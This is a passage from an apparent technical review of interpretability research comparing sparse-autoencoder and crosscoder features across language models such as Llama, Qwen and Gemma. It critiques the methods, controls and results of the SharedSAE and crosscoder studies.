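$$\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_{10}^2}$$

The values calculated from the published similarities are 0.79 for sycophancy, 0.85 for evil and 0.73 for hallucination. Latents on related subjects such as torture and violence probably overlap, in which case the true values are lower. Steering Llama with the same combination of its own ten directions would show how much of each persona is lost before the translation to Qwen.

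The experiment also lacks a control that steers in random directions. Strong steering in almost any direction can disrupt a language model, and a disrupted model may well make up Nobel Prize winners. Disruption is much less likely to produce flattery, so the sycophancy result is more convincing. The evidence for all three results is example replies rather than scores.

If the sycophancy result holds up, the crosscoder has found corresponding directions that influence the output of both models. That is evidence for universality in the causal sense, which most crosscoder studies don't test. In Dhimoila and colleagues' terms, however, it shows translation rather than concept consistency, because a combination of directions can steer Qwen whether or not each direction is itself a feature. A plain linear map between the two models might have translated the personas as well, but Jiralerspong and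 Bricken, who trained such a map for another purpose, didn't try it on the personas.

### How they measured exclusivity

They used the linear map to check whether exclusive latents really were exclusive. They mapped a latent's direction from one model into the other, then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the mapped one, at strengths from 0 to 10, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" A Claude model compared the two models' replies and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a latent whose effect doesn't transfer at all scores 5. The crosscoder isn't used to train the map, so this check is partly independent.

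Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 latents of each type and kept only those that fired, had an accurate description and produced a recognisable effect when used for steering. Latents from the reserved sets mostly scored close to 5. In the standard crosscoder, the scores of the 500 most one-sided latents for each model clustered near 5 and near 1, and the cluster near 1 was larger than it was for the reserved latents. Shared latents scored almost the same under both designs.

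A score of 5 can also mean that the transfer failed. In one example, steering Llama with its latent for floating islands made it describe itself as a floating island resort. Qwen, steered with the mapped direction, repeated that "the user is the user". The judge found no similarity, so the latent counted as fully exclusive. But Qwen probably does have some representation of floating islands, and its output may have broken down before the theme could appear. At the other extreme, a latent for legal time limits counted as fully shared because both models became fixated on the word "problem".

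There may also be an error in the mapping. The map takes an activation **a** to *W***a** + **b**, where **b** is a constant shift. If steering adds *s***d** to the first model's activations, the corresponding change in the second is

$$\big(W(\mathbf{a} + s\,\mathbf{d}) + \mathbf{b}\big) - \big(W\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}\big) = s\,W\mathbf{d}$$

The constant **b** cancels, so the mapped direction should be *W***d**, but the formula in the paper's appendix gives *W***d** + **b**. If the experiment followed that formula and **b** is large, every transferred latent pushed the second model partly in the same irrelevant direction, which would inflate the exclusivity scores. In three of the five published examples, Qwen drifts into repetitive phrases about "the user". Such an error would likely cause this, but strong steering alone might too.

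### Latents for national narratives

The best-known results are about politics. Qwen's reserved set includes a latent that activates on text about human rights and political dissent in China, which Jiralerspong and Bricken call a "CCP alignment" feature, after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Suppressing this latent made it answer more truthfully, and amplifying the latent made it defend the government. Llama's reserved set included a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. Amplifying it made Llama assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect.

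These two latents passed more checks than most. Both had the maximum exclusivity score, and across 30 prompts both had a strong effect in their own model and almost none in the other. Each was also specific to a country. When the researchers asked Llama to describe Italy while amplifying the American latent, it described the United States.

The second pair of models was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Comparing them revealed another latent for alignment with the Chinese government, but this is not an independent replication, because DeepSeek built its model on one of Qwen's. The researchers also found an unexpected latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it made the model try to reproduce song lyrics, though it mostly invented them, and amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for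 a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

To test how reliably such latents appear, Jiralerspong and Bricken retrained the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen with smaller reserved sets and with different dictionary seeds.

| Subject of the latent | Standard | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
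| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hong Kong's status | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taiwan's status | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Origins of COVID-19 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| South China Sea disputes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic calls the findings "reasonably consistent", as the first latent appeared in all five runs with reserved sets and the second in four. But the standard for a match in the table is loose. In the 3 per cent run, the match for American exceptionalism was a latent for political rhetoric, "particularly in contexts involving strong claims about American politics". Whether the narrower latents appeared varied with the seed, although every run compared the same two models. A list of exclusive latents from a single run therefore depends partly on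 chance in training the dictionary.

The standard crosscoder's latent for alignment with the Chinese government ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor who checked just the most one-sided latents would have missed it. The low rank also means the latent had a sizeable direction in Llama. The other design has no such direction because the researchers ruled it out in advance.

### Most exclusive latents mark no difference in behaviour

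Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the exclusive latents don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour. Qwen's reserved set had 5,129 latents that were active and accurately described, and Llama's had 4,133. A random sample of those with the maximum exclusivity score includes latents for topics that both models can presumably write about, such as hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama's set, and leap years and traditional marriage customs in Qwen's.

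There were too many latents to read by hand, so the researchers had Claude flag those that might matter for safety. It flagged 251 in Qwen and 351 in Llama, most of them for general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Many had a close counterpart in the other model's reserved set. Both sets contained latents for software exploits, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and the two models refused such requests in similar ways.

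The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. If so, these duplicates are evidence against universality in the causal sense. But duplicates would also appear if the reserved sets were too large, or if the two models used a shared concept in slightly different contexts, as in the exclusive pairs that Minder and colleagues found in fine-tuned models. A simple test is whether the two latents in a pair fire on the same tokens. If they do, the crosscoder has probably split one concept in two.

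### Lacking a direction and lacking a concept

An exclusive latent means only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart, so Jiralerspong and Bricken do not infer from Qwen's latent that Llama lacks information about the Chinese government's positions. Llama could encode the same information across several features, or it could identify the government's arguments without having a single direction that makes its output endorse them.

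The evidence doesn't fully support even the claim that Llama has no linear counterpart. The reserved sets are no evidence for it, because they rule out a counterpart by design. The exclusivity score is relevant, but it relies on a single linear map that was trained to fit activations on average and may do badly on rare subjects. A more direct test would be to train a linear classifier on Llama's activations to predict when Qwen's latent fires. If it succeeded, Llama would have a direction that tracks the same text, and steering Llama along that direction would show whether it has the same effect.

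### What a fixed split can say about universality

Jiralerspong and Bricken set the proportion of shared latents at 90 per cent in the main crosscoder and at 98 and 94 per cent in the other two versions, so these numbers don't estimate how much Llama and Qwen have in common. Reconstruction quality doesn't favour one split over another either, since the FVE was 0.817 both with no reserved latents and with 10 per cent of the dictionary reserved.

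Testing a wider range of splits could be informative. The crosscoder becomes little more than two separate SAEs when half the dictionary is reserved for each model and nothing is shared. If the models have many features in common, reconstruction should get worse as the shared set shrinks, because the dictionary has to store each common feature twice. The rate of decline would show how much the crosscoder gains from sharing, although it would still only measure which features occur on the same text.

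The strongest evidence for universality in the study may be a result that the researchers present as a weakness of the standard crosscoder. Many of its most one-sided latents had an exclusivity score near 1, which means that a separately trained linear map carried their steering effect from one company's model to the other's. These latents were the least likely to be shared, and errors in the map would have made transfer harder. The scores cover only latents with a recognisable steering effect, and they depend on a language model's ratings of replies that were often incoherent. Even so, they suggest that Llama and Qwen share more directions than the labels on their latents imply.

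## One dictionary for four language models

Jiralerspong and Bricken fixed the proportion of shared latents before training, so their experiment couldn't show how much Llama and Qwen agree. Ognev and colleagues tested agreement between language models much more thoroughly with SharedSAE, published in September 2026. SharedSAE is a single dictionary of 32,768 latents for four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters each: Qwen3-1.7B from Alibaba, Llama-3.2-1B from Meta, OLMo-2-1B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Gemma-3-1B from Google.

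The motive for sharing a dictionary was to avoid training and labelling a new one for every model, as researchers currently do. A shared dictionary would need labelling only once. But a label carries over only if the latent responds to the same thing in every model, so most of the paper tests whether it does.

Ognev and colleagues extended Jiralerspong and Bricken's alignment algorithm from two models to four and used it to align 4 million positions in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages in English. They took activations from about 85 per cent of the way through each model. At 93 per cent of the aligned positions, all four models encoded the same text as a single token, so differences in tokenisation should matter little.

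### How SharedSAE works

Each model *m* has its own encoder, which computes a strength for every latent from that model's activations alone. The dictionary then has to choose 128 latents for the current position. In joint selection, it divides each model's list of strengths by the length of that list, adds up the results, and keeps the latents with the highest totals:

$$\mathbf{f}^m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E^m(\mathbf{a}^m)\big), \qquad I = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m \frac{\mathbf{f}^m}{\lVert \mathbf{f}^m \rVert}\Big)$$

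The division matters because typical activation sizes differ between these models by up to three orders of magnitude. Suppose the dictionary may keep only one latent. Model A gives strengths of 3 and 4 to latents 1 and 2, and model B gives 600 and 800 to latents 2 and 3. The raw totals are 3, 604 and 800, so the dictionary keeps latent 3 and A has no influence on the choice. After the division, each model contributes 0.6 and 0.8. The totals are then 0.6, 1.4 and 0.8, so the dictionary keeps latent 2, which is active in both models. When Ognev and colleagues left out the division, Gemma contributed 93 per cent of the total, and Llama and OLMo contributed almost nothing.

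In half of the training steps, one model picked at random determines which latents are used for all four. This trains the dictionary to work with any one of the models alone. In a smaller test run, when Gemma alone determined the latents, the FVE for its activations was 0.727 with this training and 0.155 without it.

Whichever way the dictionary chooses the set *I*, each model keeps its own strengths for the chosen latents, and its own decoder rebuilds its activations. The decoders also have to rebuild each model *n* from every other model's strengths, multiplied by a factor *s* that corrects for the difference in scale:

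$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}^m = \sum_{i \in I} f_i^m\,\mathbf{d}_i^m + \mathbf{c}^m, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{m \to n} = s \sum_{i \in I} f_i^m\,\mathbf{d}_i^n + \mathbf{c}^n$$

The loss adds the average error of both kinds of reconstruction, plus a small term that revives dead latents.

Unlike a standard crosscoder, SharedSAE gives each latent a separate strength in each model and can run on one model alone, which lets researchers measure how much the models disagree. But the relative decoder norm is no longer useful, because training keeps every decoder direction at length 1.

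The models therefore share a numbered list of latents, but each model has its own directions for them. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, criticise earlier shared dictionaries for vision models because they align the indices but leave each model with its own version of every concept. They instead project all the models' activations into one space and describe them with one shared set of directions, plus a private set for each model. The shared set alone explained 54 per cent of the variance, and adding the private sets raised this to 60 per cent. A common set of directions would make a dictionary easier to reuse, but universality doesn't require one, because two networks can have identical features in different coordinates, as the example of rotated networks showed.

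### What sharing costs in reconstruction

The figures in the paper come from several training protocols, and absolute scores from different protocols aren't comparable. For the main results, Ognev and colleagues trained on 3.9 million positions until reconstruction stopped improving or they had made 64 passes through the data. For the ablations, which remove one component at a time, they used an earlier protocol with 800,000 positions, 256 active latents and ten passes. Some controls use a dictionary trained for only eight passes.

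The table gives the FVE on unseen text under the main protocol. A dedicated SAE is one trained on a single model. USAE and SPARC are the two methods from vision research, retrained on language models.

| Dictionary | Mean | Gemma | OLMo | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.838 |
| SharedSAE, solo selection | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.795 | 0.794 | 0.804 |
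| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.750 | 0.743 | 0.760 |
| SPARC, joint selection | 0.732 | 0.631 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.769 |
| SPARC, solo selection | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 | 0.693 | 0.690 | 0.679 |

SharedSAE explains 96.6 per cent as much variance as four dedicated SAEs. If the models had little in common, its single dictionary of 32,768 latents would have to represent four unrelated sets of features, and we would expect it to explain much less.

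The crosscoder's low mean is less informative. Much of the shortfall comes from Gemma, whose activations are by far the largest. On the other three models, the crosscoder averages 0.687 and SharedSAE 0.798. The crosscoder also has to reconstruct all four models' activations from a single activation per latent, while SharedSAE has four. The paper doesn't describe the crosscoder's settings, so part of the gap may come from poor tuning.

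Ognev and colleagues also replaced each model's activations with their reconstruction and let the model continue predicting text. They scored the result on a scale where 1 means the model predicts as well as before and 0 means it does no better than when its activations are replaced with their average. SharedSAE scored 0.957, dedicated SAEs 0.963 and the crosscoder 0.882. SharedSAE trailed dedicated SAEs by a wider margin on a more sensitive measure, the divergence between the original and altered predictions, which was 0.330 for SharedSAE and 0.274 for dedicated SAEs.

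### Why each model should choose alone

Ognev and colleagues compared activation strengths by correlating each latent's activations in one model with its activations in another, counting a zero wherever a model didn't select the latent. With joint selection, those zeros fall in the same places for every model, which alone can produce a high correlation.

Suppose joint selection picks a latent at a fraction *p* of positions. At those positions its strength has mean μ and standard deviation σ in both models, but the two strengths are completely unrelated. The correlation over all positions is then

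$$\rho = \frac{(1-p)\,\mu^2}{(1-p)\,\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

An average latent in this dictionary is active at about 0.4 per cent of positions, so *p* has little effect on the correlation. If σ is half of μ, the correlation is about 0.8, even though the models' activations have nothing in common except the positions where the latent is active, which the method chose for all of them. With solo selection, the score falls if the latent fires at different positions in different models.

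The next table gives the median over latents. The last column shows how many of a latent's 50 strongest positions in one model are also among its 50 strongest in another.

| Comparison | Median correlation | Shared top positions (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE, joint selection | 0.90 | 33.5 |
| SharedSAE, solo selection | 0.785 | 31.5 |
| Dedicated SAEs of different models, matched post hoc | 0.43–0.45 | 13.5 |
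| Two dedicated SAEs of Qwen, matched post hoc | 0.77 | not reported |
| SPARC, joint selection | 0.94 | 34 |
| SPARC, solo selection | 0 | 0 |
| USAE | 0 | 28 |

SharedSAE keeps most of its agreement when each model selects latents alone. Under this solo selection, 86 per cent of its latents have a correlation above 0.5, against 35 per cent for post-hoc matching. This comparison favours post-hoc matching, because each latent could be matched to its best partner in the other dictionary even if another latent had the same partner. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) had already used post-hoc matching to compare language models.

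The two Qwen dictionaries provide the kind of baseline that McCann's study of network seeds lacked. They describe the same network and differ only in their dictionary seed, yet their median correlation after matching is just 0.77. The median falls to about 0.45 when the dictionaries describe different networks, so changing the network reduces agreement substantially, at least when nothing in training encourages a match. However, Ognev and colleagues tested only one pair of seeds, on one model.

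SharedSAE's 0.785 is slightly above the 0.77 for the two Qwen dictionaries, but only SharedSAE was trained to make its latents correspond, so the difference isn't evidence that features match better across four networks than within one. The comparison does show that latents from different networks can correspond much more closely than they usually do when the dictionaries are trained separately.

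SPARC's median correlation of zero overstates its failure. When latents were selected separately for each model, Gemma used only 7,719 of them, while the other models used between about 23,000 and 31,000. Pairs that include Gemma are therefore compared on a small set of commonly used latents, where the correlations are 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs include thousands of rarely used latents that don't correspond, and these bring the overall median to zero. SPARC was also at a disadvantage because its training always selects latents jointly, and because the version measured was trained for eight passes, compared with 32 for the USAE and 62 for SharedSAE. Even so, SPARC's median fell from 0.94 with joint selection to zero with separate selection, which shows that joint selection can hide a lot of disagreement between models.

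At any one position, all four models shared an average of 59 of their 128 chosen latents. Reconstructing each model's activations from those 59 alone gave a mean FVE of 0.725, nearly as high as the 0.746 from an equal number of the model's own strongest latents. The overlap varied little with token frequency, content type or position in the text, so agreement on common words such as "the" can't account for it.

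### What the controls rule out

The simplest control uses no dictionary. Ognev and colleagues matched each raw dimension of one model's activations with the most correlated dimension of another's, and the median correlation was 0.14. Agreement between the models barely shows in their original coordinates, as we would expect of networks trained from different starting points.

Firing rates could also create spurious agreement, since two latents that fire often will often fire together by chance. The researchers therefore shuffled the pairing of latents between models, but only among latents that fire about equally often. In 100 shuffles, the correlation was about 0, the overlap of the top 50 positions was 0, and about 3 of the 128 selected latents coincided at each position. The real values were higher than those in every shuffle. The effective number of models using a latent, which is 4 when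 all use it equally often, was 3.88, but shuffled pairings gave 3.65. Equal use is therefore weak evidence that models use a latent for the same thing, and Thasarathan and colleagues' firing entropy has the same problem.

#### A direct linear map

The shared dictionary explained more of the target model's variance than a plain linear map between the models did. Ognev and colleagues fitted the linear map to 1.7 million positions, and it explained 61.0 per cent of the variance on average. After eight passes of training, the dictionary explained 72.6 per cent. It did better for all twelve ordered pairs of models, by between 8.5 and 17.9 percentage points.

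However, the dictionary had an unfair advantage because the scaling factor *s* in its scores depends on the target model's own response at each position, information the linear map does not receive. Under the earlier protocol, replacing this factor with one fixed number per model lowered the FVE from 0.602 to 0.545. A similar drop here would remove about half of the dictionary's average lead, though the dictionary would probably still win.

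A good linear map shows translation in Dhimoila and colleagues' sense, but not that latents match one to one. As a control, Ognev and colleagues therefore predicted one model's latents from another's in two ways. The first used each latent to predict only its own counterpart, and the second used a fitted map that could combine any of the latents. The direct pairing explained 69 to 74 per cent of the variance, and the fitted maps explained 66 to 70 per cent. If the true correspondence mixed several latents, the fitted maps should have done better. This is good evidence that the latents match individually, although they were trained to match.

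#### The geometry of the decoders

All the measures so far depend at least partly on the selection of latents. The decoder directions don't, but the models have different coordinates, so we can't compare directions across models. One solution is to compare the angles between directions within each model. If the latents for "dog" and "cat" have similar directions in Qwen, they should also have similar directions in Llama. Rotation preserves angles, so two networks that were exact rotations of each other, with matching dictionaries, would have identical sets of angles.

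For latents that all four models use, the correlation between the models' angles was 0.31, and 0 after shuffling. Another measure, SVCCA, finds the combinations of dimensions that correlate best between two sets of directions and averages those correlations. It was 0.34, against 0.17 after shuffling. The models' geometries are therefore related, but they agree much less than the firing patterns do, and far less than they would if they were exact rotations of each other. Some of the shortfall may be noise, because most pairs of directions in a space with over a thousand dimensions are close to right angles, so small errors can hide the pattern. These figures also come from the dictionary trained for eight passes.

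#### Removing the cross-reconstruction loss

The cross-reconstruction loss directly rewards latents that correspond across models, so the ablation that removes it is one of the most important tests. Both columns use the earlier protocol.

| Measure | With cross-reconstruction loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dedicated SAEs' FVE | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| FVE from another model's strengths | 0.602 | 0.042 |
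| Median correlation of activations | 0.874 | 0.698 |
| Shared top positions (of 50) | 20 | 10 |

The correlation of 0.698 without the loss is weaker evidence than it seems that the models agree without being trained to, because they still trained with one common selection of latents, which also encourages agreement. The paper also doesn't state which selection rule the correlations in this test use, but 0.874 is much closer to the main result for joint selection (0.90) than to the one for solo selection (0.785). If they do come from joint selection, then by the formula above, unrelated strengths could produce a correlation of 0.7 when σ is about two thirds of μ. The ablation should be repeated with solo selection.

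The first row of the table shows that adding the extra loss to align the latents doesn't worsen each model's own reconstruction. We therefore can't use reconstruction quality alone to distinguish the aligned dictionary from others that describe each model equally well.

#### Other text, and planted concepts

The dictionary might have learned peculiarities of FineWeb-Edu, so the researchers repeated the solo measurements on Wikipedia. The median correlation was 0.72, and all four models had 21 of their top 50 positions in common. They conclude that the sharing is "a property of the models, not of the shared training text". The result supports the narrower claim that the agreement doesn't depend on one collection of text. All four models were still given the same Wikipedia articles, so the agreement could come from regularities in English that are easy to recover from almost any network.

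They also built three synthetic models that share 512 known concepts. The shared dictionary was as good at recovering these concepts as separate SAEs that the researchers matched afterwards. As in Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic test, the models were built to have the same concepts, so the test can only show whether a shared dictionary finds them.

#### The missing control, and a small test without TopK

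The main gap is that no experiment in the paper or its appendices uses an untrained network. Ge and colleagues' crosscoder fitted sizeable directions even to a network that had learned nothing. If four untrained networks also agreed on the latents, the agreement would reflect the text rather than anything the networks had learned.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used this kind of control. It searched the raw dimensions of language models for interpretable features, then repeated the search on models with random weights. None of 175 candidate features reached the threshold in untrained versions of a Qwen and a Gemma model, though 11 did in an untrained Mistral model. The result is encouraging, but the study used neither SAEs nor joint training. A dictionary trained to produce agreement between networks might find more of it, even when their weights are random.

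The appendices contain a test without TopK, but it covers only 66 latents. Ognev and colleagues classified latents by which models select them and found 1,144 that only one model used regularly. For the 66 of these whose correlation across models was below 0.2 or undefined, they examined the encoders' responses before any selection. In 41 cases, another model also responded at the positions where the first responded most strongly, and in one more case it responded weakly. The other 24 latents were active in only one model, 21 of them in Gemma.

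That leaves 0.07 per cent of the dictionary as clearly exclusive. This figure doesn't measure the share of features that the models don't have in common, because every choice of latents during training applies to all four models. A latent useful to only one model takes a place that could have gone to one that helps the others too, so training discourages such latents.

### Attaching new models to a frozen dictionary

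In joint training, all four models influence the latents, so a latent could be a compromise that fits each model passably without being a feature of any. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze a trained dictionary and attached new models to it, training only each new model's encoder, decoder and constants. The original models' latents can't change to fit the new model, so this works only if the new model's activations contain the information those latents track.

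They first left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and attached the omitted model. They then attached three new models to the full dictionary: a hybrid, a chat version of a model already in the set, and a model from another company. The final column compares each result with that of a dedicated SAE.

| New model | Why it is a useful test | FVE, solo | Share of dedicated FVE |
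|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Llama, OLMo or Gemma, each left out in turn | The dictionary never saw it | 0.769–0.812 | 97–98% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Mostly linear attention | 0.779 | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Chat training | not reported | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | Made by Tencent | 0.795 | 101% |

For the models left out in turn, these percentages are relative to dedicated SAEs that scored lower than the fully trained ones in the earlier table. Relative to the fully trained SAEs, the same four results are between 93 and 96 per cent, which is still close given that the frozen latents were chosen without the left-out model.

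Qwen3.5-2B is the most interesting of the added models because three quarters of its blocks use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size, whereas ordinary attention lets a model look back at every earlier token individually. Despite this difference, its latents had a median correlation of 0.784 with those of the original models, the same as in joint training. Adding the model worked only when its latents were selected using that model alone for half of the training. Otherwise, its solo FVE was 0.349.

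The attached models also matched the originals on particular latents, such as one that responds to praise and another that responds to "would" in hypothetical statements. On six such latents, the correlations between three attached models and the original four ranged from 0.64 to 0.99.

This is stronger evidence than joint training provides, but the new encoder is in effect a large set of classifiers trained to imitate the original models' selection of latents. A classifier can succeed by using correlated information, as in the earlier example of legal text. The high FVE makes this less worrying, because latents that don't match the new network's real structure should reconstruct its activations poorly. Attaching an untrained network to the same frozen dictionary would show how much of the success comes from imitation.

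Kim, Mun and Han (2026) found much the same with a different design in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. They trained linear adapters that map the activations of four language models into one dense space, froze the space, and trained a single SAE on it. Any two of the four models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents at a given token position. OLMo-2-7B, added later through its own adapter, shared as many. The agreement among the original four is partly built in, because the adapters' training directly rewards placing the models' activations close together in the common space, but the SAE was not trained on OLMo's activations.

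Before training the dictionary, Kim and colleagues tested whether a linear map could connect each of nine candidate models with a Llama model well enough to identify the matching text among 4,096 possibilities. The maps succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time for four candidates, but less than 5 per cent of the time for the other five, which included Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. The researchers excluded those five, so their results apply to models already known to be compatible.

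The failures don't necessarily mean that the excluded models have different features. SharedSAE worked with a smaller Gemma without trouble, while the crosscoder and SPARC both did poorly on it. Unusual activation scales may be causing the simpler methods to fail. Still, a study that includes only compatible models can't show how common compatibility is.

### Shared meaning and shared function

To test whether latents have the same meaning in all four models, Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 sampled latents and scored how well each description fitted the latent in each model. The scores include clarity (how well the description identifies the latent), responsiveness (whether the latent responds to what the description covers) and purity (whether the latent responds to little else).

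Descriptions transferred well between models. Those that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four, and the scores for clarity, responsiveness and purity correlated between models at about 0.92. But only 17 per cent of the sampled latents had a shared description that passed the clarity threshold in any model, so the evidence for transfer comes from the minority of latents that are easy to describe. Sharing a dictionary doesn't explain the low coverage, because dedicated SAEs did no better under the same procedure.

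In another test, the researchers described each latent separately for each model, then compared the four descriptions. For 88 of 90 latents, all four named the same concept. But the researchers had picked these latents partly for their high correlation between models. Such latents tend to have many of the same top passages in every model, so descriptions based on those passages were likely to agree.

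In a coarser test, the researchers found latents that detect ten broad categories of content in one model, then checked how well the corresponding latents detected the same categories in the others. SharedSAE kept 100 per cent of the accuracy, and post-hoc matching of dedicated SAEs kept 97 per cent. The choice of measure matters because even dictionaries whose latents correlate only moderately look almost perfectly aligned on broad categories.

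#### What the latents do

The evidence that a latent has the same effect in different models is weaker. A fourth score, faithfulness, measures whether changing the latent produces the behaviour in its description. It correlated between models at only 0.37 to 0.46, depending on how the researchers chose the descriptions. They also used two scores from other research. The score for how well a latent reflects the input correlated at 0.52, and the score for its effect on the output correlated at 0.48. A latent that strongly affects one model's output therefore tends to affect another's, but there are many exceptions.

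These correlations compare only the strength of the effects. To compare their content, the researchers added the same latent's direction to each model and listed the 30 tokens it made more likely. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, against 0 for mismatched latents. This overlap understates the agreement, because two models may promote different words for the same concept, or even words in different languages. A latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words with a similar meaning in Qwen. Other latents promoted only incoherent fragments of words.

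Steering gave clearer results. Ognev and colleagues steered all four models with 12 shared latents and had language models judge whether the concept appeared in the output, without telling them the conditions. Moderate steering raised the share of continuations containing the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. Doubling the strength raised it by 30 to 42 points, but the text became noticeably less coherent. Steering with random latents at equal strength changed the share by at most 4 points. Jiralerspong and Bricken's persona experiment lacked this control, so the steering evidence here is more convincing. Latents for topics and styles worked best, while those that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, never steered any model.

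The researchers also replaced one model's activations with a reconstruction from another model's latents. On the scale from 0 to 1 described earlier, the receiving model's predictions scored 0.94 on average, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 when the reconstruction came from its own latents. The divergence from the original predictions roughly doubled. The receiving model can evidently use most of the translated information. But the experiment tests all the latents together, so it can't show that each one plays the same part in both models. Ognev and colleagues claim only partial functional alignment.

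### Size, language and depth

All four original models are small, and the models added later have at most about 2 billion parameters. Nobody has yet shown that a sparse dictionary of this kind works for much larger models. Kim and colleagues connected models with up to 14.8 billion parameters to their dense space, but for the largest, Qwen3-14B, mapping activations into the space and back preserved only 59 per cent of their variance. They attribute such losses in wide models to the space having fewer dimensions than those models' activations.

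The text was almost entirely English, which is a reason for caution. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) aligned five small models, one of which (Mamba) uses no attention, by rotating each model's average activation for a text into a common space. Given a text's activation in one model, they could find the same text in another more than 90 per cent of the time. When they fitted the rotations only to English prose, accuracy on program code and other languages was 29 to 36 per cent. Including such texts in the fitting nearly doubled the accuracy on them, from 45 to 84 per cent in a matched test. The models' activations for code and other languages do correspond, but English text alone doesn't reveal how.

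The evidence on depth is mixed. Gabriel and colleagues found the best alignment at the final layer and much worse alignment in the middle, where their rotations identified the right text only 26 to 40 per cent of the time. But they had just 200 short texts in each set, and unrestricted linear maps did considerably better at those layers. Kim and colleagues used layers halfway through their models, with far more data, and matched nearly every text. Under the earlier protocol, SharedSAE translated between models slightly better at mid-depth (an FVE of 0.652) than near the end (0.602). The small sample and the restriction to rotations therefore probably explain more of the poor alignment in the middle layers than a lack of common features does.

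Rare latents are the hardest to assess. In a sample of 100,000 positions, 19,190 of SharedSAE's 32,768 latents fired at fewer than 0.1 per cent of positions in every model. This was below the researchers' cut-off, so they couldn't classify these latents by which models use them. Some rare latents match closely across models. One for the word "free" fires about 50 times in 100,000 positions, and its 15 strongest positions are the same in all four models. But the researchers chose such examples because their top positions coincided, so the examples don't show how the other rare latents behave.

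## Do the shared latents come from the networks or from the method?

Ognev and colleagues compared two dictionaries of the same Qwen model that differed only in their training seed, and found noticeable differences between them. A crosscoder's shared latents could also depend partly on the training method, not just on the networks. To find out how much, researchers can keep the network fixed and vary the dictionary, or train a dictionary where there are no features to find.

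### Two dictionaries of one network

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the dictionary seed. Because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, they paired latents across dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as recurring only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

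The 30 per cent figure comes from dictionaries of 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of latents recurred. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, and about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as dictionaries were added, and the curve that fitted it best levelled off above zero, so some latents would probably never have a counterpart.

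These percentages depend heavily on the settings. Overlap fell when the dictionaries had more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90 per cent of latents recurred. The lower figures are the relevant ones, because recent comparisons between language models use large dictionaries with TopK or BatchTopK.

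Many of the latents that fail to recur are easy to interpret, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that another dictionary will contain the latent. One such latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could tell passages where the latent was active from those where it wasn't with about 87 per cent accuracy. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated.

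### Which latents recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent recurred in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions.

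Many latents recurred in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. If every latent had the average 75 per cent chance of recurring in each of the 95 other dictionaries, the probability of one appearing in all of them would be 0.75<sup>95</sup>, or about one in 700 billion. The network evidently determines some latents far more firmly than others.

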